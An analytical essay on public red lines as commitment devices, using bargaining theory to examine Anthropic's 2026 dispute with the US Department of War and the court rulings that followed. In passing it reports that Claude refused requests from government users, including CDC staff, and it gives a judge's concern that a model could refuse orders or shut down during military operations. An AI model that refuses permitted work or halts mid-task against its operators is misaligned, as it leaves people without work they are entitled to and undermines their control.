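# Public red lines as commitment devices in bargaining between AI companies and governments

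## What a red line is and what the two sides bargain over

In dealings between an AI company and a government, a red line is a use of the company's product that the company publicly says it will not permit, whatever the government offers or threatens. In 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, refused to let the US Department of War (the administration's current name for the Department of Defense) use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted no such exceptions, and the dispute ended in penalties and lawsuits. Bargaining theory, a branch of economics, is one way to analyze such refusals. By refusing publicly, a company shows the other side what it wants and also makes backing down later more damaging to itself. That added damage may change what a government can get.

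In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named the two excluded uses, listed the penalties the department had threatened, and wrote that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". This fits the definition closely, because he acknowledged the threats and refused anyway. A red line can still move when the facts behind it change, but not in return for payment or under pressure. Amodei allowed that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but objected that today's models are too unreliable to run them, and offered to work with the department on improving reliability.

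### Preferences, prices and safeguards

A preference, unlike a red line, gives way when the offer is good enough. Amodei's statement also expresses a "strong preference", which was for Anthropic to keep serving the department with its two exceptions in place. Failing that, the company would help transfer the work to another supplier. It was prepared to lose a customer it wanted to keep rather than permit the two uses. A government that hears a first refusal can hardly tell whether it faces a red line or a strong dislike of some use, because the two look the same until somebody makes a better offer or a serious threat.

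A supplier can lower its price from $250 million to $200 million without being seen as a different kind of supplier. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) observed in *An Essay on Bargaining* that convincing commitments usually rest on a principle rather than a number. If a union vows never to take less than $2.07½ an hour, the employer can reasonably ask why it would not take $2.02¼. If the union instead insists that wages follow the cost of living, and that principle yields the same figure, it has a natural place to stop. A red line on use rests on a principle from the start, so it also provides a natural place to stop.

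A red line is a position about what the company will agree to, and nothing in the product has to enforce it. This distinguishes it from a technical safeguard, which is part of the product, such as training that leads a model to refuse a task or software that detects and blocks a forbidden request. Two courts have examined this in Anthropic's case, with different emphases. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), found that the usage policy covering the department's work was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means and could not directly see what the department did with the model. The version of Claude for national security customers included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could not interrupt the model.

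The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, instead emphasized in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A model can be trained to refuse some tasks even if the limits in dispute exist only in a contract. The district court also described a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, in which Claude refused staff requests because they were using the ordinary commercial version. The distinction matters a good deal for bargaining because a built-in safeguard keeps working even if the company loses its resolve, while a contractual line depends on the customer keeping its word and on the company being ready to act if the customer does not.

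### Permission to use a general-purpose model

The two sides bargain over the written terms of use. Unlike the maker of an artillery shell, the maker of a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that follows instructions in ordinary language, does not know even roughly what the buyer will do with it. By Amodei's account, the department was using Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. The D.C. Circuit noted that the same technology could in principle identify a military target, decide that the conditions for attack were met, and launch the strike. The written terms therefore have to set many of the limits that design sets for a single-purpose weapon.

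The department wanted an all-lawful-uses clause, a contract term that lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the supplier. How much the clause permits depends on how well the law has kept up with the technology. Amodei's example was that US agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that a powerful model could assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life. On that view, the clause grants far more than it seems to. The department can reply that elected legislators should close any such gap, and that a supplier should not do so by contract. Chatham House, in *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026), observed that contract negotiations now decide the most consequential questions about how states may use AI, because the international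 frameworks are voluntary.

The two sides also disagree about what they are bargaining over. Anthropic has described its exceptions as concerning "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the department's side, argued that a critical supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. The majority on the D.C. Circuit leaned toward the department's view, holding that weighing the competing risks is the job of the President and the Secretary of War, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. A government that thinks it is bargaining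 over two uses it seldom needs could concede them easily, but the same exceptions become much harder to concede if it thinks the dispute is over who decides. Assurances about how rarely the exceptions would matter will not help much in that case.

A restriction is harder to split than a price. Schelling warned that economists' favourite examples mislead because they mostly involve things that people can divide or compensate each other for. If a drainage ditch costs $1,000 and is worth $800 to each of two neighbours, one expects them to share the bill. But if a scout troop needs a scoutmaster for ten hours a week, and each neighbour would give eight hours to have the troop, one of them must do the whole job. Together they would gain, but it is far from certain that the other neighbour will compensate him with cash or gardening. A use restriction resembles the scoutmaster's job because a company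 that permits even a little mass surveillance has given up its red line against it.

A company might well offer the government a lower price in return for keeping a restriction. It is more awkward for the government to pay the company to drop a red line, because accepting the money would show everyone that the line could be bought. Schelling mentions a similar obstacle in business, where two firms may forgo a sensible side payment because their stockholders would misunderstand the motive for it.

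The parties can still compromise by dividing a list of restrictions item by item. Anthropic, for instance, agreed to drop most of the limits on its list but kept two. The parties can also argue about definitions, such as how much human involvement makes a weapon less than fully autonomous. But they have no continuous scale, like the price in a house sale, on which to move towards each other.

### The government's three roles

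The obvious remedy for a private buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms is to buy elsewhere. A government has other remedies as well, because it deals with an AI company in three roles.

The Department of Defense is first a customer. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and nobody disputes that it may choose its vendors.

The government is also a regulator. The legislature writes the laws that determine what is lawful, and the executive writes the rules for public purchasing. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every department contract for AI services. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes federal procurement rules in preparation that would go further by requiring AI vendors to grant irrevocable rights for lawful government use. Such a rule would remove the question of permitted uses from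 individual negotiations.

The government also holds coercive powers. One is the supply chain risk designation, a US government finding that excludes a supplier from defence systems on national security grounds. Another is the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth warned the department might use to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. According to the district court, Hegseth raised both at the meeting where the two sides discussed contract terms. Schelling observed that in tariff talks on cheese and cars, one country can improve its position by threatening a purely punitive change in some other tariff, but only if it can get that threat onto the agenda. The other country can protect itself by refusing to discuss anything except cheese and cars. A company that sells to a state can hardly insist on such a limit, because the officials who buy from it work for the same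 government that can punish it.

The company has no comparable powers, but it can withhold its product and speak in public. It is also one supplier among several. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. But a large AI company has many customers besides the defence ministry, so it can usually survive losing a government contract.

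### Gains from a deal, and what happens without one

*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) illustrates the basic bargaining situation with the sale of a house. Aruna will sell for anything above £50,000, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. The £20,000 between their limits is the gain from a deal, which economists call the surplus. Both want to trade and disagree only about how to share the surplus.

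How they share it depends partly on each party's outside option, the best it can get without a deal. Muthoo shows that an outside option strengthens a bargainer only if it is good enough. Suppose that Aruna and Mohan, being equally patient, would settle at £60,000. If another buyer has offered Aruna £55,000, nothing changes, because Mohan knows that she would rather take his £60,000. If the other offer is £65,000, Mohan has to match it. A government's outside option is usually a rival company's model, perhaps on less restrictive terms, and the company's is the rest of its business. By Muthoo's reasoning, a rival gives a government leverage only if the government would prefer the rival's model to the deal already in prospect.

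An impasse here means a failure to reach a deal when some deal would have left both sides better off. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) used the word in its broader everyday sense, for negotiations that had stopped. Negotiations can also stop because no deal would benefit both sides, as when a ministry would really rather have no model than a restricted one and the company would rather have no contract than an unrestricted one. Outsiders find it hard to tell the two cases apart because neither side has any reason to publish the worst terms it would accept.

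In Muthoo's example, Aruna keeps her house if the talks fail, and Mohan cannot damage it. A government may be able to do that kind of damage by escalating, which means going beyond declining to buy and harming the company's other business. Chatham House made roughly this distinction. It noted that restrictions on use are very common and that a buyer who dislikes them can find another seller, but that Hegseth also appeared to threaten to cut Anthropic off from every firm that supplies the department. Anthropic depends on some of those firms for chips and cloud storage. Such a threat worsens the company's outside option, so it would lose much more than the contract by refusing.

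Courts have not settled how far a US government may lawfully go in acting against a company that refuses its terms. In August 2026, the district court held that the department was free to choose its vendor but that the broad measures against Anthropic were illegal. In September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the department in a case about an exclusion under a different statute, and treated Anthropic's refusal as the rejection of an essential contract term. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

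### The power to bind oneself

Schelling argued that the party with less room for manoeuvre often does better in a negotiation, and that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Take a buyer's agent whose board has authorised at most $16,000 for a house and cannot meet again for months. Even if the seller knows the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, the agent cannot pay more, so the seller must choose between $16,000 and no sale. The agent's weakness wins the concession, unless the seller has already bound himself to accept no less than $19,000. Schelling recalled much later, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of a game theory book he had not read, and then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

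A commitment device is an act that makes a later retreat damaging or impossible, taken so that others will expect no retreat. A public red line can be one. It is backed only by what the company would lose by going back on its word in front of employees, customers and everyone else who heard it, not by a board or a legal bar. A red line can serve this purpose and still be sincere. Anthropic maintained that dropping its restrictions would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had set it up, and it may have meant that. Schelling thought that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using the tactic by calculation, by intuition or by accident. The effect on the other side's expectations can be the same in each case.

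The example of the agent leaves out most of what makes the real case difficult, because the seller in it believes the limit is real, takes no offence at it, and cannot hurt the buyer. When does drawing a public line get a company terms that it could not have got by negotiating quietly? When does it provoke the government into escalating instead? When does the government believe the line, given that companies have changed their minds before and might do so again for money or out of fear?

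## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War

Anthropic and the Department of War negotiated privately over contract wording for several months before their dispute reached the courts. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out what had happened in an order of 27 August 2026, using emails, sworn declarations and the government's file. Neither side disputed most of the facts in the order.

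### Two limits in force since 2024

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department of War used the model "in connection with various military operations", according to an April 2026 court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). From March 2025 the agencies had their own version, Claude Gov, through Anthropic's partner companies. Anthropic loosened its usage policy for them, and by January 2026 the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Throughout this period, it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

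For nearly two years the department did not treat those two limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the department and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, approved Claude for sensitive but unclassified work at the highest certification levels. The agreement worth up to $200 million followed in July, and in August the GSA arranged to offer Claude to all three branches of government. According to the district court, the department identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026. So the department wanted a different contract in 2026, while Anthropic's position on the two uses was not new.

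That change came in fall 2025, when Anthropic and the department began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept an all-lawful-uses clause, which would cover contractors and subcontractors as well as the department. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two.

### The arguments in private

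Between 4 December 2025 and 4 March 2026, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. Lin found that the tone stayed respectful to the end.

Amodei argued against autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability, based on Anthropic's training and testing of Claude. In an email on 15 January, he told Michael that the proposed limits came from understanding "how these particular models behave", including their failure modes, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

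On surveillance, Anthropic also worried about reliability, specifically that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But its main argument was that the law has not kept up with AI. Two American civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT (2026), supported this argument in a brief to the D.C. Circuit. They described how much data the department and other agencies collect, and argued that existing law is inadequate for what AI tools can do with it.

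Better models would weaken the argument about weapons, as Amodei has more or less acknowledged, but strengthen the one about surveillance. The weapons argument is also a warning any manufacturer might give about its product, while the surveillance argument involves a judgement about which lawful actions the government should be allowed to take. The department's objection is strongest against the surveillance argument.

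That objection was about accountability. The department held that elected officials and the commanders under them decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier has no right to add its own limits. In one email, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". Hegseth later wrote that the Commander-in-Chief and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". In April, Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, wrote in a post that military authority and operational control "belong to the Commander-in-Chief and Department of ...", according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology.

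There was also a practical worry that a model might not do what a commander asked when he was relying on it in the middle of an operation. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael argued that contract terms stricter than the law gave Anthropic an "operational veto."

Talk of a veto stems partly from a meeting on 4 December. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at the meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the red lines. Michael later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operational decisions. Lin treated it as an offer to relax the limits, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in those decisions. Both readings are understandable. A commander can plan around a flat prohibition because it settles the matter in advance. Exceptions granted case by case are less restrictive,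 but they require an officer to call the company during an operation, which the department said it would not accept.

### The arguments in public

Both sides were also making their case to the public. Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" term into AI contracts, in a section headed in part "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". After that, Michael could hardly sign a contract with two exceptions unless Hegseth was willing to depart from his own order.

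Amodei published a long essay the same month calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and he gave the New York Times an interview on the subject on 12 February. Press reports citing unnamed sources described the talks and quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Michael and Amodei both wrote about the "noise", and Amodei complained about senior officials' public remarks.

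A remark about a military operation added to the mistrust. Michael later said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one of the department's operations while speaking to a software vendor that supports them. The two courts describe what seems to be the same episode differently. The D.C. Circuit described a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the use of Claude in an overseas operation then under way, and wrote that this left the department uncertain whether the model would perform as needed. Lin could not tell from the government's file whether the executive had doubted Claude's competence, the morality of the operation or something else. She found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the department from using Claude in the operation, and noted that Amodei had told the department, before it imposed any penalty, that the company had no objection.

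### The ultimatum and the refusal

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. The government did not dispute Heck's account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the department's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over it. He did not suggest that Anthropic's models were unsafe or open to tampering.

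He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. The alternative, compelling Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, would have meant declaring the company essential to national security.

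Lin thought these threats inconsistent, since a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it. They are hard to reconcile as assessments of risk, but they make more sense as bargaining. A designation would have made refusal far more expensive than losing one customer, and compulsion under the Defense Production Act would have made it pointless.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, in the statement that named the two excluded uses. He answered the charge about a veto by writing that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

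### The penalties, and an email about a deal

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. But agencies that already relied on it, such as the department, would have six months to phase it out. He accused Anthropic of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the department and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the transition.

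A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted his own order on X, calling the decision "final". He directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", though Anthropic was to continue serving the department for up to six months.

In an early ruling, reposted online as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, Lin gave examples of how far these orders reached. The President's order would stop the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. Hegseth's order would bar a company from defence contracting if its customer service chatbot ran on Claude. Lin added that the government had never before applied the supply chain risk label to a domestic company.

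Agencies began complying within hours. The GSA suspended Anthropic's models on the platform it runs for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. An internal State Department message contained instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed early the next week.

The formal justification came after the announcement. Michael's four-page memo is dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's post. He wrote that a problem that might have been manageable had become "an unacceptable national security threat" during the negotiations. He cited Anthropic's insistence on terms stricter than the law, its supposed approval role, its conduct in the press and the remark about the military operation. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received a letter about it the next day.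 On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all department systems within 180 days. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that it did not receive one determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March.

Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when he emailed Amodei about Anthropic's latest draft. He had reviewed it with the department's lawyers. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time.

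Lin took this email as further evidence that the security finding was a pretext. The email also suggests that Michael, who had been negotiating for the department since December, thought there was a deal that both sides would have preferred to none. If he was right, the breakdown was an impasse in the strict sense. But a negotiator short of time has good reason to sound optimistic, and two sides can be "very close" on everything except the most important clause.

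The emails in the court record end that day. The same day, The Information, a technology news site, published what it described as an internal memo from Amodei to his staff. In it he called much of what the department and OpenAI were saying about their new agreement "just straight up lies".

### What the penalties cost

Anthropic told the district court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the department by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it, and investors had raised similar concerns. One partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Several law firms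 had suggested to their clients that defence contractors might want to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

The large figures are Anthropic's own forecasts, although the government offered no evidence to rebut them. The estimate in Lin's order is of the losses Anthropic would suffer if all the measures took full effect, not its losses so far. Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) that by September Anthropic was saying the designation had already cost it billions in lost business.

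The government replied that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had kept growing. Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended the measures before her on 26 March, after about four weeks. Her reasoning is fair for the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors, but she had no power over a separate designation under a different law, which stayed in force while the company grew. The growth suggests that Anthropic could survive exclusion from the department's own supply chain, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the company could have survived the wider measures.

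### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two statutes that define the term differently. Congress requires challenges under one of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic sued in both Washington and San Francisco on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (the 2018 Act) |
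|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party may do | sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the law protects | national security systems | covered information technology products |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
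| Outcome | unlawful (27 August 2026) | lawful, by 2–1 (25 September 2026) |

Both laws allow an exclusion only if it is necessary to protect national security and "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The 2018 Act also requires the agency to notify the supplier and let it respond beforehand, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay.

The early rulings went in opposite directions. Lin's order of 26 March suspended the measures before her, but left the department free to stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI during an active military conflict. As MeriTalk explained, the two rulings together meant that Anthropic could not contract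 with the department but could still work with other agencies. Defence contractors could use Claude, though not in their work for the department.

The government meanwhile kept dealing with the company. On 7 April Anthropic announced a programme to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and ten days later Amodei discussed collaborating on it with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, began deploying Mythos at about that time.

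### The August judgment

Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that Congress had aimed § 3252 at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and that openly insisting on a contract term is not such an act. The government argued that a company this stubborn might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way, but she found no basis for that inference.

The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared under oath that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has deployed it, and that the department and its cloud providers test every new version before use. Michael dropped the shut-off claim in his next declaration, a week later, and discussed only the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future update.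 Lin observed that many suppliers of defence software could do the same.

Lin also found procedural faults. Neither the government's file nor the six identical notices that Hegseth sent to congressional committees discussed any less intrusive measure. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that the order for contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic had no statutory basis. Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a hearing first, and that it had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements. She rejected Anthropic's argument that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

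She ruled that Anthropic was entitled to have the designation and Hegseth's order set aside, and to a permanent injunction against the agencies that had carried them out. She refused the government's request for a seven-day delay. Even if a court strikes down every penalty for refusing a deal, the government does not have to accept the company's terms.

### The September decision and the rehearing petition

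At a D.C. Circuit hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted that a court could second-guess Hegseth's judgement of the risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", the legal blog Notice & Comment reported.

The judges split the same way on 25 September. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under the 2018 Act. He relied on Claude's built-in restrictions, its past refusals, and the disagreement over the overseas operation. Reuters quoted his warning about the "deeply sobering prospect" of models that shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail.

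Lin asked whether Anthropic would secretly sabotage its own product, and found no reason to think so. Katsas was concerned with a different danger, that a model could refuse an order because it was working as its maker intended. That could happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and a law about what "any person" may do to "manipulate" a product leaves more room for this concern than one about an "adversary".

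The different wording does not explain all of the disagreement. The D.C. Circuit also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the department had given the company prompt notice and then a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion, and had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulating AI. Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic's conduct met the Act's definition at all. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words suggest that it had other threats in mind.

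Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported the company's warning that American firms could be punished for refusing the department's demands. The Secretary must still find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that nothing less intrusive will do. But if courts defer heavily to those findings, a supplier that refuses a contract term will have to assume that the threat of designation is real.

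A summary of the D.C. Circuit case dated 16 November lists it as ongoing and mentions no settlement. Four days later Morse wrote that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The Ninth Circuit in San Francisco had put the government's appeal against Lin's March order on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

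## How binding oneself can win a concession

Anthropic drew its red lines in public and did not get the terms it wanted. In theory, binding oneself can still win a concession, and Schelling explained fairly specifically how.

He was writing about the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to its buyer, the owner would accept much less, and both know this. So whatever price one insists on, the other knows he would compromise rather than lose the sale. They reach a bargain when one makes a final concession because he thinks the other will not concede.

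The buyer would therefore like the seller to believe that he will pay at most $16,000. Saying so is not enough, since any buyer would say it. Schelling's answer was to "make it true". The buyer could move his business out of the neighbourhood, so that the house was worth only $16,000 to him, but then he would gain nothing by buying it at that price. A better option is to make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and to forfeit $5,000 if he does. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, so he would rather go without the house. Once the buyer has shown him the bet, the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

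To hold the buyer to $16,000, the forfeit must be at least as large as the $4,000 he gains from buying at that price. If it were only $1,000, he would still be willing to pay almost $19,000, and a seller who knew this could hold out for that price.

Another weakness Schelling pointed out is that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, since the third party gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000. Bets with many people would be harder to cancel. A public red line is more like many bets than one, because a government can hardly ask all of a company's employees and customers to release the company from its word.

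Most of Schelling's real-life examples involve an audience. Union officials who want $2 an hour, and expect an offer of $1.60, may persuade their members that the firm can afford $2 and that any negotiator who comes back with much less is incompetent. The officials then cannot accept $1.60 without losing control of the members or losing their own jobs, and the firm faces a strike that the officials can no longer prevent. American diplomats negotiating under a law passed by Congress are similarly bound if Congress will not meet again in time to change it. Governments also make public statements before a conference to stir up opinion at home that will not allow concessions. A company that publishes a red line may have much the same effect on its own public, whether or not it means to.

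### What the tactic needs

The other side has to see the commitment. Otherwise, as Schelling put it, the device is "a needless surrender of flexibility". When a bargainer stakes its reputation, outsiders must also be able to see both its opening position and the final outcome. This is a problem for defence contracts, because the public may never read their terms. A company that publicly insists on restrictions is not bound very tightly if it could quietly sign a contract without them.

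A commitment also needs to reach the other side before that side commits itself. Schelling imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever says them first wins, because the other can only take the offer or leave it. But if a buyer and seller bargain by post, each may sign a binding letter before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale. In the 2026 dispute, the department had known about Anthropic's two exceptions for months from private talks. But Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" term into contracts on 9 January, and by the time Amodei published his refusal on 26 February, the department had its own public position to defend.

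A commitment is also useless if nobody believes it. If only some people in the imaginary society treat "cross my heart" as binding, only they can use it, and only with sellers who know that about them. Schelling gives the example of a stranger who threatens to stab himself on the doorstep unless he is paid $10. The threat works better if his eyes are bloodshot, because he looks more likely to carry it out. A company that looks sensible and has a great deal of money at stake may find it harder to convince a government that it would act against its own interests.

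Even a convincing commitment fails if it leaves the other side nothing worth accepting. An owner who will not take less than $17,000 will not sell to the buyer who has bet that he won't pay more than $16,000. Schelling used an idea from accident law, the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision. A driver who speeds up until he cannot stop leaves that chance to the other driver, who has to give way. The tactic fails if the other driver cannot stop either.

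### A worked example

An example with invented numbers makes the argument more exact. A government and an AI lab can end up with an unrestricted deal, a restricted deal or no deal. Higher numbers mean better outcomes. The government makes a final demand, and the lab accepts or refuses.

| | Government | Lab, no red line | Lab, breaking cost 5 | Lab, breaking cost 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted deal | 100 | 10 | 5 | −15 |
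| Restricted deal | 70 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| No deal | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What happens | | unrestricted deal | unrestricted deal | restricted deal |

Without a red line, the government demands unrestricted use. The lab would much prefer the restricted deal, but it accepts because its payoff is 10 if it accepts and 0 if it refuses. The government can safely ignore any earlier threat by the lab to refuse.

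Suppose that the lab has publicly ruled out the disputed uses and would lose 25 by going back on its word. Accepting the unrestricted deal is now worth 10 − 25 = −15 to the lab, so it would refuse, and the government knows this. The government must choose between a restricted deal worth 70 and no deal worth 50, so it takes the restricted deal, and the lab gets 40 instead of 10. The lab never loses the 25, because it never has to break its word. The government still does better than it would with no deal, but the commitment has shifted 30 from the government to the lab, which gives the government some reason for resentment.

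With a breaking cost of only 5, accepting the unrestricted deal is still worth 5 to the lab, which is better than no deal. The government therefore demands unrestricted use and the lab gives way, ending with 5 when it would have had 10 if it had said nothing. The red line helps the lab only if the breaking cost exceeds 10, which is what the lab gains by taking the unrestricted deal over no deal. Below that level, raising the cost only leaves the lab with less when it backs down. Muthoo states the general rule that the tactic improves a bargainer's position if and only if the cost of backing down is high enough.

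People who can choose their own penalty for backing down often set it too low. In an experiment in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023), one player announced the smallest offer she would accept and chose her penalty for accepting less. Fewer than 40 percent chose a penalty large enough to make the announcement fully credible, although the other player was more likely to give in when they did. Players who disliked unequal outcomes were among those more likely to choose a smaller penalty. There was little sign that players chose smaller penalties to leave more room for a deal.

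The lab's gain also depends on the government preferring the restricted deal, worth 70 to it, to walking away, worth 50. If the restricted deal were worth only 45, the government would walk away. For the lab with a breaking cost of 25, the red line would then lose it the contract and leave it with 0, instead of raising its payoff from 10 to 40.

### How sure the government has to be

In practice a government does not know what a retreat would cost the lab. Let p be the probability, in the government's view, that the lab is truly bound, meaning that its breaking cost is above 10. If the government insists on unrestricted use, it gets 50 when the lab is bound and 100 when it is not. On average this gives it

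50p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 50p.

If it yields, it gets 70. Yielding is at least as good when 100 − 50p is no more than 70, which means that

p ≥ (100 − 70) / (100 − 50) = 0.6.

The numerator is what the government gives up by accepting the restricted deal, and the denominator is how much more it gets from the unrestricted deal than from no deal. A government that puts p at 0.55 thinks the lab is probably bound, but it still does better on average by insisting on the unrestricted deal. If the lab really is bound, the two sides then end with 50 and 0 instead of 70 and 40, even though neither made a mistake in its reasoning.

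The threshold depends heavily on how much the restriction matters to the government. If the restricted deal is worth 90 to it, a probability of 0.2 is enough. If officials think that any exception would give a supplier a say over military operations, they may value the restricted deal at only 55, and the threshold rises to 0.9. Anthropic's assurances that it wanted no such say were therefore relevant to the bargaining, apart from whether its red lines were credible. A better rival model would also raise the threshold, because the government would lose less if there were no deal.

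It is therefore puzzling that negotiators announce red lines that hardly anyone believes. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* starts from a Greek example. In May 2015, Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras assured the public that there was no chance of his government backing down on pensions and labour issues. On 13 July he signed a preliminary agreement that violated almost all of the red lines he had announced, in return for a rescue package of €86 billion. According to Tatur, most observers had thought it unlikely that Greece would stick to his red lines.

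In Tatur's model, a buyer and a seller can each try to commit to a price. Each sees that the other has tried but not whether the attempt succeeded, and most attempts fail. The attempts still affect the final price, and the side whose attempts succeed more often gets a better price. Making the penalty for breaking a commitment even larger often brings no further benefit.

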